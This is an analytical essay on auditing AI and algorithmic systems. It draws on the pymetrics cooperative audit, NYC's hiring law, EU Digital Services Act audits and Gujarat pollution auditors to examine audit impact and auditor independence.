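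Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) covers the auditor's follow-up three years after the audit. The city had defined AI, formed a steering committee, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of its tools. However, some of those assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and still had no complete inventory. The auditor could therefore say fairly precisely what the city had and had not done. The follow-up does not establish that the audit caused the progress, since two mayors had AI plans of their own and the city council passed new laws in the meantime. It also does not measure whether any tool treats New Yorkers better.

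Private auditors often can't make even this kind of check. An American auditor told Schiff and colleagues that several systems the firm had audited were no longer in use. When the auditors could return to a system, they couldn't just reuse the previous year's measures because the field had changed so quickly.

### Which audits led to visible change

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked for the consequences of audits instead of asking auditors about them. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of selected auditors in journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consulting agencies and companies that publish audit reports. They counted almost any documented consequence, including press coverage of a previously overlooked harm.

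| Who did the work | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Investigations of Facebook's advertising | A settlement required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads |
| Civil society | The American Civil Liberties Union's case against welfare cuts in Idaho | A court stopped cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities |
| A non-profit law firm | Foxglove's challenge to the grading of British school-leavers | The authorities abandoned the grading algorithm |
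| A regulator | The UK Information Commissioner's work on TikTok | A fine of £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Consulting agencies | ORCAA's audit of HireVue | Unclear effect on the product |
| Academics | Gender Shades, a test of commercial facial analysis | Better products, though most academic audits have no clear effect |

Journalists' audits had the greatest visible impact, including the abolition of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Published reports that companies had commissioned led to some reforms and promises of more. Birhane and colleagues found little change that they could attribute to audits by the study's three consulting agencies, whose work most resembles ethics-based auditing as the 2021 papers describe it.

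The HireVue case shows how hard it is to attribute changes to an audit. Birhane and colleagues write that the company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. According to ORCAA, HireVue had already begun to remove the facial features before the audit. The complaint, the bad publicity, the company's own research and the audit could each have contributed, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2020 without one of them.

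The comparison favours adversarial audits, so it doesn't show that they work and collaborative ones don't. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose prominent journalists and campaigners, who are prominent partly because they have succeeded. Journalists often start from a tip that something has gone wrong, so they have more to find. Confidentiality also hides what hired auditors achieve. Suppose consultants get 40 of 100 clients to repair a serious fault, but only two of those clients say so publicly. Journalists investigate 50 systems and get 10 repaired, all publicly. The public record would show ten successes for the journalists and two for the consultants, although the consultants succeeded twice as often.

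Courts and regulators also brought about much of the change in these examples. Idaho stopped its welfare cuts because a judge ordered it to. An auditor may not need a court order when the system's owner cooperates, but a cooperative owner can still refuse an expensive repair.

Birhane and colleagues think the outcome of an audit depends less on the type of auditor than on the audit's purpose, target and scope and how auditors communicate the results. They call any auditor with a contract "internal", so ORCAA counts as internal in their paper. They think an audit has more impact when the auditors name a specific system and demand a specific response, and critics found ORCAA's HireVue audit too general for that. Joint development could help because the owner's staff can identify the exact setting to change, but it could also lead auditors to write so tactfully that they don't demand any response.

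Outside audits have changed some systems without a court order. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter responded to complaints about its cropping algorithm by dropping it for most image previews. In the Netherlands, external audits showed that an algorithm connected with student grants discriminated, and affected people obtained some redress. Repeating the Gender Shades test helped companies reduce their error rates but not eliminate them, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Gender Shades is probably the best evidence that an audit can improve a product, because researchers measured the same errors again. The auditors chose the test without the companies' involvement.

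### Tools with little evidence behind them

Auditors and owners who design a method together often build it from existing tools, such as questionnaires, documentation templates and fairness software. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked whether the creators of such tools had tested them. They found 1,313 different papers in two academic databases and added the tools from five earlier reviews. They included tools that offered a concrete method and specified who should use it or which stage of a system's life it addressed. They left out statements of principle, tools for governments and tools that suited only one type of model.

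That left 226 tools, and only 82 of them, or 36.3%, came with any evidence that they were usable or effective. (The paper gives 151 as the number of tools without evidence, which must be a slip, because 226 minus 82 is 144.) Even a hypothetical case study or a test that the code ran properly counted as evidence, so the share of tools shown to make a real system fairer must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

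Kuehnert and colleagues may also have undercounted the tested tools, because they looked for evidence that the creators had published with the tool and could have missed later tests by other people. Some of the tools counted as untested came from experts who had consulted the intended users. A tool without published evidence may work well, but an auditor has no good way of knowing.

Of the 82 tools with evidence, 78% addressed developers and fewer than 10% addressed affected communities. About a quarter dealt with monitoring a system after launch. The 2022 interviews showed roughly the same gaps, so auditors may have neglected the public partly because they had few tested tools for involving it. Only two of the 82 covered a system's whole life: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and the fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues. A fixed checklist is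 thus among the better-tested tools available, though its creators tested it with practitioners and did not measure its effect on finished systems.

### What has changed since 2022

Publication of audit reports has changed most, because some laws, such as New York City's hiring law, now require it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18, less than 5%, had posted an audit report.

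*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the New York law, and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. In its summary of the research for policymakers, the Ada Lovelace Institute partly blames the law's "theory of change". Lawmakers apparently hoped that embarrassment would make employers drop biased tools, but this was unlikely to work when so few employers published audit results.

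Published reports can also be too reassuring. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed.

The same researchers tried to find out whether the hiring tools had improved. They could match only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and most gave no version number or other sign of whether the tool had changed. If an impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had repaired the tool or different people had applied. Comparability over time, a supposed strength of fixed tests, requires auditors to record what they tested as well as use the same formula.

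The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, has produced a second set of public reports. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024. These were legal compliance audits, but the auditors had considerable freedom because the Act sets no specific threshold for how much evidence is enough. The auditors treated the same legal requirements inconsistently, and their methods often lacked technical depth.

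The auditors had used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These techniques work well for an accounting control that stays the same until somebody changes it, but less well for a recommendation algorithm that responds to each user. For example, Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok offers explanations would miss that these were false. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated accounts and observe what the platform recommends to those accounts. They also warn that too much standardisation would leave auditors unable to adapt to different platforms.

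Two other recent papers point to similar problems. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, and finds that an audit can arguably comply with the relevant standard and still fail to deliver what the standard's creators wanted. *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects and their Impact* (2026) introduces a method for judging whether AI projects serve sustainability and the public interest, which had been applied to two cases when the paper was submitted. It notes that the comparability of results from very different cases and the impact of audits in general still need discussion.

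There is less evidence from inside companies. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, an undated study of internal auditors in Malaysia, found that they used well-known international frameworks but had to adapt them to each context, and that the practice was still immature. This agrees with the 2022 interviews, though one study from one country is limited evidence. The 2022 findings seem out of date on whether audits are published, at least where a law requires it, but still largely accurate on inconsistent methods and the neglect of results.

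### A study that could show an effect

None of this research compares joint methods with fixed ones either. Kim and colleagues write that truly testing whether their own framework works would require a randomised study over several years, which they considered beyond the scope of their paper. The same kind of study would be a good way to test the competing claims about joint methods.

Suppose many employers that use similar hiring tools agree to take part in a study. The researchers sort the tools into groups of three with roughly the same age, size and error rates, and draw lots within each group to decide how each tool is treated. The first tool gets an audit with a fixed checklist and measures. For the second, the auditor and owner work out the questions and measures together. The third gets no audit until the study is over. The two kinds of audit should have equally skilled auditors and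 the same number of hours, since otherwise the study might only show that longer audits find more.

All three groups should know from the start that outsiders will test their tools a year later. At AstraZeneca, the approaching audit alone prompted managers to start preparing. Comparison with the third group would show how much of any improvement came from expecting a test. It would also account for changes that affect every employer, such as a new law.

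Outside examiners test every tool before the audits and again a year later, without knowing which audit each tool had. If the examiners measured only impact ratios, the fixed audit would have an unfair advantage because its checklist had directed the owner to those numbers. The examiners should therefore draw up their own list of harms with applicants, include some that the law doesn't cover, and keep the list from both auditors and owners. They might check whether a qualified applicant with a stammer gets an interview, and whether someone who asks for an alternative to the video receives one.

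They should also settle the measures in advance. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its videos. Watching a video now affected personalisation much more than in the original studies, while liking a video or following an account affected it less at first. Changing the measure alone, or how strictly the researchers judged two sets of videos to be similar, could lead to completely different findings.

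Some tools will go out of use during the year. The researchers must not drop them from the study, because an audit that persuades a company to scrap a terrible tool may be the most successful one. The examiners should test whatever replaced the tool, even if that is a person reading applications, and count the result towards the tool's original group.

The researchers should also record how many faults each audit found and how many the owner repaired. Suppose fixed audits find 60% of the serious faults and owners repair half of those, or 30% of the total. Joint audits find only 50%, but managers who helped choose the measures repair 80% of those, or 40% of the total. The joint audits would then do more good despite finding fewer faults. The best argument for joint methods implies this result, and the opposite result would count heavily against it.

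Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of the tools still have a serious fault a year after a fixed audit and 40% do after a joint one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tools in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

With a third group of the same size, the study needs about 280 tools. If the true difference were 10 percentage points instead of 20, each group would need nearly 400. A study with 20 tools in each group could reliably detect only differences of around 40 points or more, so joint methods might still be considerably better or worse even if it found no difference. At a modest 200 hours per audit, the 188 audits in the first two groups would take 37,600 hours, or about 22 years of one person's work.

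Researchers could start by planting the same ten faults in copies of a hiring tool and counting how many of the faults different teams find with each method. This would take weeks instead of years, but it would measure only how well the methods find faults. It wouldn't show whether a joint method makes owners more willing to act, because no managers would have budgets to protect.

Legislators are in the best position to run the full study because they can already require companies to have audits. A city with a law like New York's could keep the required calculations for every employer and randomly choose half of the employers for an additional, jointly developed part of the audit. The employers would pay for most of the work, and the city would pay mainly for the examiners who return a year later.

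## Whether an auditor who helps shape the method can stay independent

An auditor and a system owner who work out a method together have to meet often, share information and reach agreements, and afterwards the auditor may find it awkward to fail the owner. Whether this makes the auditor less independent depends on what "independent" means. Writers on auditing use the word for at least four things:

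- Organisational independence: no manager at the owner can instruct, promote or dismiss the auditor.
- Financial independence: the auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the owner.
- Freedom to choose: the auditor decides what to examine and how.
- Freedom to judge: the auditor reaches its own verdict and can publish it.

Birhane and colleagues call an assessment independent if the people who do it work separately from the team that built the system, even if both teams have the same employer. Joint development doesn't affect this separation or change who pays the auditor. A university researcher who spends a month arguing with a company's engineers about measures still doesn't report to their boss. Joint development mainly reduces the auditor's freedom to choose the method, which can make even an honest verdict misleading.

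Suppose a company has privately tried five measures of fairness on its hiring tool, and the tool had a 30% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real measures overlap, so the true chance would usually be lower. The company proposes a measure that it knows the tool passed, and the auditor agrees, repeats the test honestly and publishes the result. Nobody interfered with the auditor's judgement, but readers learn very little about the tool.

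Medicine has the same problem. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews of drug trials which found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company. The trials can be rigorous, but bias enters through selective publication, generous interpretation and other choices the researchers make around the experiment.

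Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* lists several conditions for an independent audit. The auditor should be paid before the results arrive, have no other financial relationship with the company, and not tell the company the details of the investigation. An auditor who strictly followed the last condition could not develop a method with the owner.

### The pymetrics audit

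Pymetrics sells a screening test of twelve computer games. An employer's most successful staff in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games, and a model learns how their play differs from that of a comparison group. Applicants then play the same games, and the model recommends those who resemble the successful staff. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on earlier players, usually more than 10,000, who have given their sex and ethnicity. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, the company retrains it or abandons it.

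*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of this process that a Northeastern University team carried out in the summer of 2020. The paper calls it a "cooperative audit" because the company gave outsiders access to inside information.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University. The team had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent that shut out auditors without other funding and exploited graduate students. The contract set the price at $104,465, in three equal instalments, with the last due within 30 days of the end of the research, scheduled for 31 July 2020. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe the payments as "up-front" in their report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. That is not quite accurate, but the team did receive all the money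 before it delivered its findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment because of a bad verdict.

The company could still have declined to hire the team again. University researchers have less reason to worry about this than a consultancy does, and Brookings notes that the academics who audited pymetrics were more thorough than ORCAA was at HireVue. This fits the theory that financial dependence makes auditors less critical, but two audits are far too few to establish it.

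According to Wilson's web page on the audit, Wilson signed a promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics. This protected the company's secrets, but a promise not to take later work from pymetrics itself would have done more to protect the auditor's independence.

### What the auditors agreed not to ask

Pymetrics had much more influence over the scope. Before the audit began, the team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio, the choice of groups, or the company's practice of testing models for bias only after training them. The team also agreed to leave out combined groups, such as Black women. Pymetrics had shown interest in testing these, but the relevant American regulators did not recognise them. If the company had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard the law did not set, someone might have sued.

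This exclusion could hide a disparity, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model assesses 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. It passes 35% of the Black women and 50% of each other group. The pass rate is 50% for all men and 42.5% for all women, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio between Black and white applicants is also 0.85. The model satisfies the four-fifths rule for both sex and ethnicity, although Black women pass at only 0.7 times the rate of everyone else.

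| Decision | Who made it at pymetrics |
|---|---|
| Fairness rule, measure and groups | The company, with the auditors' agreement in advance |
| Specific questions | The auditors, within those limits |
| Which finished models to examine | The company, which drew five at random and added two others |
| Test cases | The auditors, mostly in secret |
| Verdict | The auditors |
| Publication | The auditors, after the company had 30 days to respond and without its trade secrets |

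This is almost the opposite of the division of work Mökander and colleagues proposed, because the company helped limit the questions while the auditors kept most of their methods to themselves.

Pymetrics knew about one kind of attack before the audit began, because the work plan attached to the contract included a test using training data that came entirely, or almost entirely, from white men. The auditors acknowledge that the company knew they might use synthetic data, but their claim that they did not reveal their methods in advance is slightly too strong.

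### What the auditors found

The auditors had unusually good access. They spent a day with the staff, read internal manuals and received the source code. They also received eight of the notebooks in which data scientists build models. One was blank and seven came from real clients, including one with all its data. At the end, the auditors watched a data scientist build and release a model, to check that pymetrics used the code they had examined.

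The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five ethnic groups, and the models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. The team then acted as a dishonest client, who might supply data from only one kind of employee or have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. The team could not get a biased model past the checks, because the code either failed to find a model that passed or removed the bias.

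The software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing a model. Pymetrics instead required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and had a second data scientist review the answers. The auditors thought this gave reasonable protection, since releasing a biased model on purpose would take two dishonest employees.

The most probing test concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median result for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might misrepresent them. They filled the gaps in the test data by other methods and retested the model. It still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, a range that includes the 50th and 70th percentiles clients usually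 use. The auditors had found a plausible fault that the company's own measure did not reveal, and they showed that it made little difference to the result.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the audit's limited scope and assuming the company had acted in good faith. They needed that assumption because they could not check directly whether the earlier players in the bias test resembled real applicants, and relied partly on pymetrics' own study of how many people disclose their sex and ethnicity. Brookings advises auditors not to assume good faith and to look for signs that a company has manipulated what it hands over.

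Wilson also told HR Brew (*What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that the team had not tested whether the tool selected people who would be good at the job. The auditors were computer scientists and did not feel qualified to judge psychological games. An applicant might reasonably care more about whether the tool selects the right people than about its code.

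### Critics and replies

Young and colleagues made the most detailed criticism. Four of the eight people who wrote the 2021 paper worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. The company had paid for the research and limited its scope. Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted the paper. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. They gave the team credit for disclosing the funding and the limits, but did not think disclosure solved the problem.

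The 2021 paper anticipates part of this criticism. Pymetrics staff contributed to its background, design and discussion, but did not write or change the audit's methods or results. The audit team alone wrote the earlier report to the company, and the contract barred pymetrics from editing it. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, Polli replied to another critic, the researcher Mona Sloane, that cooperation was needed only to give the auditors access to the code.

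These replies are fairly convincing that the verdict was independent, because Pymetrics could not dictate the result, could not stop publication and did not know most of the tests. They are much less convincing about the scope, because the auditors had agreed not to question the company's definition of fairness. Access to the code also doesn't answer Sloane's objection that a cooperative audit checks only whether a tool works as intended and ignores matters such as who develops it.

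Publicity also caused problems. The contract let pymetrics use the university's name and logo in a press release about the project, regardless of what the auditors found. Young and colleagues cite a May 2020 company post, published before the research was due to end, about inviting outside experts to look at its code. Later, according to TechTarget, Polli contrasted the audit with HireVue's by claiming that it had covered the entire pymetrics platform. The auditors had examined only the game-based screening product.

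Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, a non-profit that trains AI auditors. He told HR Brew that reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue came from "a consulting gig" and were not audits. He wanted independent standards, certified auditors and no feedback loop to the company. Under that definition, an audit could not include joint development. But without the company's help, the team could hardly have discovered that the software let a data scientist skip the bias test.

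A later audit of the same product, for New York's hiring law, was a more typical commercial arrangement. BABL AI (2023) gave an opinion on bias tests that the company had presented, and declared that its fee was unrelated to its decision. This rules out a bonus for a favorable opinion, but the auditor may still want the company to hire it again the next year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence about how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

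About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit for plants that exceeded it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

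Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Few studies of auditing follow the effects this far.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool, the re-checks or the bonus for accuracy. It is still good evidence that auditors become less honest when the companies they audit can choose and pay them.

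The Gujarat example carries over less well to the choice of method. There, a technician could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Auditors cheated by writing down false numbers, which a re-check could catch. In an AI audit, both sides can honestly report the right number for the wrong measure, and a re-check would confirm it. A second auditor would also need the same version of the system and full records of the tests. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant that polluted too much, but a voluntary ethics-based audit usually has no authority behind it.

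The experiment suggests that joint development is most dangerous when the owner can replace the auditor, because the auditor could then lose work by rejecting the owner's suggestions about the method. An auditor whom someone else assigns and pays can use the owner's helpful advice and reject the rest without losing income.

### Paying from a pool

A regulator could collect a fee from every owner, keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each audit. The auditor and owner would begin work on the method only after the draw. Owners could not shop for a lenient auditor, but they could still explain how their systems work.

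Auditors chosen at random would still need the right expertise. Wilson's team could test the code at pymetrics but not the psychology, so a random computer scientist couldn't properly audit whether the games predict performance. The regulator could draw from the four or five firms that understand a given kind of system. For the most advanced AI there may be fewer, and some will already have worked for the company or its competitors. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* suggested an industry body that companies fund together. This would prevent each company from choosing its own auditor, but the industry as a whole would still control the budget.

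### Revoking licences

Mökander and colleagues would revoke both licences when a system fails, so that auditors are not too easy on their clients. Suppose an auditor would lose future contracts worth $200,000 by failing a client, and the auditor's licence is worth $2 million in future profits. The auditor can then expect to make more money by being lenient as long as the chance of losing the licence is below 10%. Brookings points out that harm from algorithms tends to fall on separate individuals and is hard to identify, so the real chance of losing the licence may be much lower.

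The rule would also punish auditors for bad luck. Suppose an auditor works carefully for 50 clients, and each client's system still has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. The chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so careful auditors would soon lose their licences. Worse, the auditor and the system owner would both have a strong motive to hide a failure.

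It would be better to punish negligence. In financial accounting, according to Brookings, auditors are liable if their negligence lets a client commit fraud, and they have a harder time defending themselves if they ignored professional standards. But if auditors and system owners develop a different method for every audit, a court has no common standard with which to compare the auditor's work. The two sides would at least need a written plan, so that the court could ask whether the auditor had followed it and whether a competent auditor would have accepted it.

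Someone must also issue the licences and notice the failures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend formal evaluation of auditors, and possibly accreditation. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, propose a national incident reporting system and a board to oversee audits. More reported incidents would make leniency riskier for auditors. A board that saw many audits could also notice an auditor whose clients always passed, even if each method looked reasonable by itself.

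Raji and colleagues want third parties to take part effectively, not just auditors the company has hired. A journalist or academic without a contract has all four kinds of independence but usually has too little access, and Birhane and colleagues add that companies can retaliate. The oversight board could let such outsiders repeat part of a hired auditor's work, using the same data under the same confidentiality rules. They would have no stake in the original method, so they could also question whether it was good.

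### Separating advice from judgement

The Northeastern team's contract required it to suggest improvements as well as report its findings. This did little harm in a single audit, because the suggestions came after the tests. In a second audit, the same team would have had to judge its own advice. If it had recommended a new way to fill in missing data, and the new way had turned out worse, it would have had to report its own mistake.

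The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, bars accounting firms from designing financial information systems for companies whose accounts they audit. BABL AI cites the act's definition of independence in its statement on pymetrics.

An AI audit could use two teams. One would work with the owner and affected people on the questions and measures. The other would run the tests and give the verdict, and could add or reject measures. Without that freedom, it would have to accept any bad choice the owner had talked the first team into. Two teams cost more because both have to learn how the system works, so using two is easier to justify for a tool that screens millions of applicants than for one that sorts a company's invoices.

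### Writing the method down and reporting disagreements

Fixing the method before anyone sees a result prevents some convenient choices, but an owner has usually seen some results already. Pymetrics was retraining its models until they satisfied the four-fifths rule long before it signed the contract that made the rule the test. The owner should therefore have to disclose every measure it has tried, with the results, before the two sides agree on anything. In the example with five measures, the auditor would then know that the tool had failed some of them and could ask why.

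An owner can also use a written method to prepare for the tests, which is why Wilson and colleagues kept theirs secret. The auditor and owner can still develop the method together and keep the tests secret if they agree on the harms, measures and limits, and the auditor alone writes the test cases. For a tool that scores video interviews, they could agree that a score should not change when an applicant swaps "soda" for "pop", and the auditor could then choose several hundred other pairs of words. If the auditor deposits a dated copy of the pairs with someone else before testing, the owner can later check that nobody picked them afterwards to make the tool look bad.

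When the auditor and owner still disagree, the report could give both results and each side's reasons. A report on the invented games model would give the ratios of 0.85 for women and 0.7 for Black women, along with the company's argument that regulators do not require the second figure. Readers could then decide for themselves. Reporting both results takes little extra work, and it gives the owner much less reason to argue for a flattering measure, because the unflattering one appears anyway.

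The pymetrics contract dealt sensibly with bad findings. The company had 30 days to start repairs and could have them described in the publication, but it could not remove the finding. The paper also lists at length what the auditors agreed not to examine. Critics drew much of their material from that list, and disclosing it counts in the audit's favour.

### The law in December 2026

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law as the first of its kind in any state.

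If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same power over them that Gujarat's factories had, because a yearly audit is valuable repeat business. Independence also depends on who writes the standard. Comparable state laws require developers to publish their own safety frameworks, and an auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its framework accepts a standard that the developer wrote. That would repeat the main weakness of the pymetrics audit, even if the auditor was independent in other ways.

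Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before its provider can sell it. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. It must choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, but no outside auditor has to agree to them. A company like pymetrics could therefore meet this part of the law with less outside scrutiny than pymetrics accepted voluntarily in 2020.

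Under the EU AI Act, some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, including certain biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A notified body must be independent of the provider, and may not help design the system or do consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. The two can therefore discuss evidence, but they have very little room to design a method together. Providers can usually choose their notified body, however, so the Act protects the assessor's judgement better than its financial independence.

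The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these assessments of the listed high-risk uses. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. A provider could have a collaborative ethics-based audit in the meantime, but should hire a different firm from the one that will later assess conformity.

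### Auditors inside frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would bring auditors much closer to the companies they examine. Its four levels of assurance range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The highest level therefore does not rely on the company's good faith, which the pymetrics audit assumed.

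An auditor at the highest level would need staff to explain systems that change every few weeks, and would probably get to know those staff well. In financial auditing, Sarbanes–Oxley partly addresses the friendships that result by requiring the partner in charge of an audit to change at least every five years. A shorter period might be wise for AI companies because they change so quickly, although each new auditor would have to learn the systems again. The auditor would also have to keep its tests secret from the people who explain the systems. Wilson's team mostly managed this for one summer, with a single product.
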